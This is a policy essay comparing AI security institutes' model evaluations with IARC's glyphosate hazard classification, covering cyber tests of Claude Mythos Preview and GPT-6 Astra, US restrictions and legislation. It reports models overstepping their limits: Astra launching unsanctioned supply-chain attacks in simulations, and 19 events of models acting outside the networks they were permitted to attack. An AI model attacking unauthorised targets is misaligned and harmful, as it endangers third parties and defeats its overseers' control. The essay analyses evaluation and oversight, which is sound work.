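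The US government has also restricted models under a law meant for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the order was an export-control directive and that, by Anthropic's account, officials were worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The models returned about three weeks later, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

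The Commerce Department restricted two products and, according to the company, did not explain why in detail, whereas IARC publishes its reasons. In August, five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" and unpredictable oversight (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their letter asked for the public process and standards behind such decisions (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

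| Body | Can it test models? | Can it restrict a model? | Can it impose penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | No, it reviews studies of chemicals and other agents | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, usually by agreement | No | No |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Yes, usually by agreement | No | No |
| US agencies under the June order | Yes, if developers volunteer | Not under the order | Not under the order |
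| US Commerce Department | Yes, through the centre | Yes, through export controls | Yes, for breaking export rules |
| European Commission | Yes, and it can require access | Yes | Yes |

Since October, American politicians have proposed further powers, but Congress has not enacted them. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. On 10 November, two members of the House introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the government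 missed the deadline, developers could release the model.

The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January, and many Democrats want more oversight of AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what Congress will do about AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bills from both parties but doubts anyone can predict their scope or timing under divided government.

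### What the UK institute found in April and September 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release. Some people suspected exaggeration. *That Mythos moment*, an account by another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, says that governments wanted independent verification. AISI could provide it because it had early access to the model and had tracked earlier models' cyber skills since 2023.

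The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. It failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment.

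With only ten attempts, a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% would fit the main result reasonably well. But one success is enough to show that the model can complete the attack, just as one positive value of $r(d)$ is enough to make a chemical a hazard.

AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, but it had no authority to make Anthropic do anything.

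The second case began on 1 September, when OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, the day of the model's release, said that with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had greatly strengthened the protections against harmful use.

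On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they trust. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity.

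### A capability without safeguards resembles a hazard

Testers switch off safeguards to find out the most a model can do. The AI Security Institute acknowledged, after a different test, that such conditions do not reflect how companies offer their models to the public. IARC similarly asks whether a chemical can cause cancer under some circumstances, not how many people meet those circumstances. A rough formula separates the two questions for deliberate misuse:

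$$\text{expected harm} = N \times b \times s \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who try to misuse a model, $b$ is the share who get past its safeguards, $s$ is the share of those who then succeed against a real target, and $h$ is the average damage. Testers remove the safeguards, which sets $b$ to 1. Their success rate is then a rough estimate of $s$ for weakly defended targets, but it doesn't measure $N$ or $h$.

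Suppose 1,000 people try and $s$ is 30%. If one person in 100 gets past the safeguards, three attacks succeed. If someone publishes a trick that lets half of them through, 150 succeed. In this invented example, the risk grows fiftyfold while the capability finding stays the same. The formula matters less for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Users can often remove its safeguards themselves, so $b$ is close to 1 in ordinary use too.

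Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that sceptics of the Mythos announcement argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. Their argument is about risk. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that $N$, $b$ or $h$ was low in the first weeks, but it doesn't contradict AISI's finding, just as a low intake of glyphosate from bread doesn't contradict IARC's.

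The amount of text a model may process in a test is somewhat like the dose in an animal study. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in each attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. Critics of the mouse studies objected that nobody absorbs as much glyphosate as the mice did. That objection is weaker here, because a well-funded attacker with access to a model can pay for as much computing as the testers used. The lack of defenders in the simulated networks is a more serious departure from real conditions.

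The analogy with IARC fits the Mythos report better than the finding on Astra. AISI measured how often Astra attacked targets that nobody had told it to attack, and a chemical has no comparable behaviour to measure. The resulting rate, 29.2%, is closer to a risk estimate than "probably carcinogenic" is, but it applies only to the conditions of the test. Reading it as the chance that the public version would attack somebody would repeat the mistake people make when they read IARC's categories as estimates of real-world risk.

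Institutes also test safeguards, and IARC's method has no equivalent. Khanna (2026), a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, quotes a joint British and American evaluation in July of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" offensive cyber operations. Such a test provides evidence about $b$, so an institute can move partway from assessing hazard to assessing risk if its remit and access allow.

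Finally, testing AI can itself do harm, whereas an IARC meeting to classify a chemical doesn't expose anyone to it. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI gave models live internet access and found 19 events in which they acted outside the simulated networks they had permission to attack. OpenAI says that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. AISI stressed that no model had escaped a sealed environment, because it had allowed internet access on purpose, but called this the clearest case it had seen of such risks appearing in the real world without specific prompting. It later tightened the security of its tests.

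### How a finding could gain force

IARC's classification had an effect in California only because state law attached automatic legal consequences to IARC's list. None of the American bills described here would give a testing institute's findings the same automatic effect. The American AI Security Act would come close, but it relies on NSA reviews, and the NSA would make recommendations case by case.

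The AI Kill Switch Act, which had not left committee by late November, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the incident prompting an order must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under that definition, an institute could show in a test that a model was dangerous without giving the department grounds to act. In California, by contrast, tumours in laboratory mice were enough to put glyphosate on the state's list.

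An institute's report could also be used in court. If an AI model helped someone cause serious damage, a victim could cite the report to show that the developer knew of the danger. This would work best if the institute had sent its findings to the developer before the harm occurred. IARC's finding came too late for many Roundup users. The victim would still have to show that the public version of the model, with its safeguards on, contributed to the damage. Judge Chhabria's objection to relying on IARC alone would apply almost unchanged, because a finding that something can happen under test conditions does not establish that it happened to a particular plaintiff.

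Proving the cause might be easier than it was for lymphoma, though, because a cyberattack may leave records of which model the attacker used and what it did. A plaintiff with such records would not have to rely on a relative risk above 2. But if the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own machines, there may be no such records, and perhaps no defendant worth suing.

Buyers can act without waiting for a law or a verdict, as Los Angeles County did when it stopped using glyphosate. NIST lists an agreement under which the American centre helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. A developer could lose federal contracts over a poor result even though the centre has no power to ban its product. Insurers could similarly charge more to cover companies that use a model with poor results, or refuse to cover losses the model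 causes. That is conjecture, and an insurer would want to know how often attacks succeed and what they cost, which a capability test does not measure.

Glyphosate was unusual, which is a reason not to expect much from any of these routes. A single product had millions of users, decades of sales and a rich manufacturer, and the cancer at issue was fairly common. IARC has classified many other agents without similar consequences. An institute's finding may also go unnoticed unless an identifiable group of people can say it explains something that happened to them.

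### A second official opinion

The Ninth Circuit threw out California's warning largely because EPA and other authorities disagreed with IARC. A developer could use a reassuring official assessment in the same way, and the June order makes such an assessment more likely in the United States. If the NSA's classified benchmarks put a model below the threshold of concern and a civilian institute disagreed, the developer could cite the NSA. Outsiders could not compare the two assessments, whereas in the glyphosate case they could at least count the tumours.

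So far the official bodies have tended to work together, as the British and Americans did on Kimi K3. In the glyphosate case, pathologists disagreed about kidney tumours, and IARC and the regulators disagreed about whether a few extra tumours in mice meant anything. The result of a cyber test leaves less room for disagreement, because a model either takes over the simulated network or fails to, and a second laboratory with the same access can repeat the attempt.

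Institutes are more likely to disagree about what a result means. Two institutes could accept that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and still disagree about whether the model threatens a hospital with a competent security team. In the popular account of the glyphosate dispute, one side judged hazard and the other judged risk. That account would fit the institutes' dispute better than it fits the glyphosate one, because the institutes would be disagreeing about exposure and defences.

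### Whose evidence, and whose access

IARC reads studies that anyone can obtain, whereas AI testing institutes rely on companies to hand over most of the products they test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, a critique from a British research body, observed in 2024 that several governments had set up institutes instead of passing binding rules, and that the British institute's access depended on a voluntary commitment by developers. A company that dislikes an institute's reports could give it less time or an older version, or stop cooperating. Monsanto had no such leverage over IARC, which could evaluate glyphosate without the company's cooperation.

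AI testing institutes, however, produce their own evidence. IARC's experts had to rely on companies' mouse studies, whereas AISI chose the tests for Mythos Preview, ran them and counted the successes. In that sense, AISI's evidence is more independent of the manufacturer than IARC's or EPA's was, as long as the company supplies the model it intends to sell.

Outsiders are less able to check AISI's findings than IARC's. Crump and Portier could reanalyse the rodent data and publicly reach opposite conclusions. AISI publishes many of its software tools, but nobody can repeat its tests of a restricted model without the developer's permission. AISI also has good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker. Readers therefore have to trust AISI more than IARC, which deliberates in private but uses public evidence.

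Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, and this may skew what the public learns. NIST lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both open-weight models from Chinese companies. If the models that institutes can report on freely are mostly foreign, readers of the published record could get the wrong idea of where the most dangerous capabilities are.

The developers' incentives differ from Monsanto's as well. Monsanto spent years denying that its product was a hazard, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI announced the danger themselves, OpenAI four weeks before AISI published its Astra finding. A claim that a model is frighteningly capable can also advertise it, so an institute has to guard against exaggeration as well as concealment, which IARC did not have to do with Monsanto. With Mythos Preview, AISI largely confirmed a jump in capability but limited its conclusions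 to the weakly defended networks it had tested.

But a developer has less to lose by being candid about capability than about whether its safeguards work. OpenAI accompanied its "Critical" label with an assurance that its protections were strong enough for release. Outside tests of that assurance matter more to the public than a second opinion on the label, and a company has the most reason to discourage them.

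### Findings about products that change

Glyphosate is the same molecule that Monsanto began selling in 1974, so a study from 1983 could still bear on a decision in 2015. An AI model may change within weeks. On 13 May, about a month after Mythos Preview's announcement, AISI published results for a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10.

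The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large in the same direction almost one time in five by chance. The industrial simulation is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before. A process as slow as IARC's would have been reviewing a version that its developer had already replaced.

Some findings go out of date more slowly than others, however. A finding that a model can take over a weakly defended network remains true of that model, and it is a fair guide to the model's successors, since capabilities have generally risen. AISI thought it likely that more models with the same abilities would follow. The finding that a model could not complete the industrial simulation held for about a month. Positive findings about AI may therefore be nearly as durable as IARC's, while negative ones deserve even less reliance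 than a Group 3 classification, which IARC already warns people not to read as a finding of safety.

Safeguards complicate this further because a developer can change them without changing the underlying model. A reassuring test result may also become outdated as soon as someone finds a way around the safeguards. The dispute over Fable 5 began with this kind of worry within days of its release.

### No approved label, and no acceptable daily intake

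The Supreme Court's ruling in *Durnell* depended on EPA having approved Roundup's label and on a statute that barred states from requiring anything different. No equivalent agency covers most harms from general-purpose AI. No American agency approves what a developer must tell chatbot users about cyberattacks, and the June order expressly avoids creating a licence. A developer facing a failure-to-warn claim would therefore usually lack the defence that worked for Monsanto.

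Congress could change that. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. By November its Democratic sponsor wanted to let stricter state laws stand. A mandatory federal review could also help developers in court, if Congress combined it with a clause like the one in the pesticide law. Approval protected Monsanto, so pre-release approval, which some people favour as a safety measure, could protect AI developers in the same way. Some AI products, such as medical devices, already need a regulator's approval, as pesticides do.

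The absence of a regulator also leaves AI developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. After IARC named the hazard, EFSA could estimate how much glyphosate people ate and compare it with an acceptable daily intake. The comparison was open to dispute, but it was more useful to a toddler's parents than "probably carcinogenic". In Britain and the United States, no public body is responsible for setting an acceptable level of cyber capability for a released model, or for deciding which safeguards would bring the risk below it. OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold for Astra, judged that the model met it and decided that its own protections were sufficient.

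In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it was working with companies and other governments on thresholds for severe risks, and that they still had to agree how to respond as models approached or crossed those thresholds. In the EU, the Commission can now provide part of that response. The institutes are not to blame for the gap elsewhere, just as IARC is not to blame for the lack of a label on glyphosate, but a hazard finding is less useful where nobody has to act on it.

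### Answering to one government

IARC has many member states, and in 2026 the United States could withdraw its support but could not stop the agency publishing. The American testing centre had no such protection. In June, officials told it to halt its public assessments while they implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). A month earlier, the centre had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (ExecutiveGov, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026), but the announcement soon disappeared from the government's website. Reuters could not establish why at the time (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026), but the Journal's sources said the White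 House had ordered its removal.

Political pressure on the centre had started earlier. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained that the previous administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into a safety-testing agency, FedScoop's *Kratsios* reported. He wanted NIST to return to standards and measurement. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director within days of his arrival.

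By November the centre still lacked a permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The AP's sources were two former officials who did not want to be named. The AP put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That last claim is slightly too strong, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, after the reported order to stop. In an August letter, Khanna likewise complained that some results no longer appeared, but quoted others that had.

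The order to stop publishing drew objections from both parties. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Budd, presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. OpenAI also lobbied for the centre, which Monsanto probably would not have done for IARC. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself let its scientists publish against the White House's wishes.

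Being close to a government has advantages. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, so its findings can reach a decision-maker faster than a Monograph can. Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought the American centre's new link to the White House might bring it prominence and money. Security agencies also have a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of what a model can attack might help attackers, a risk IARC didn't face in publishing its glyphosate finding.

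Dependence on one government also does not always stop an institute from publishing. AISI published the Astra finding within weeks of the model's release and disclosed the failures in its own testing. Institutes in different countries could also protect one another's work. In 2024 AISI, the British institute, counted ten bodies of its kind. When the American centre said less publicly in the summer of 2026, AISI was able to keep reporting on American models because American companies still chose to give it access.
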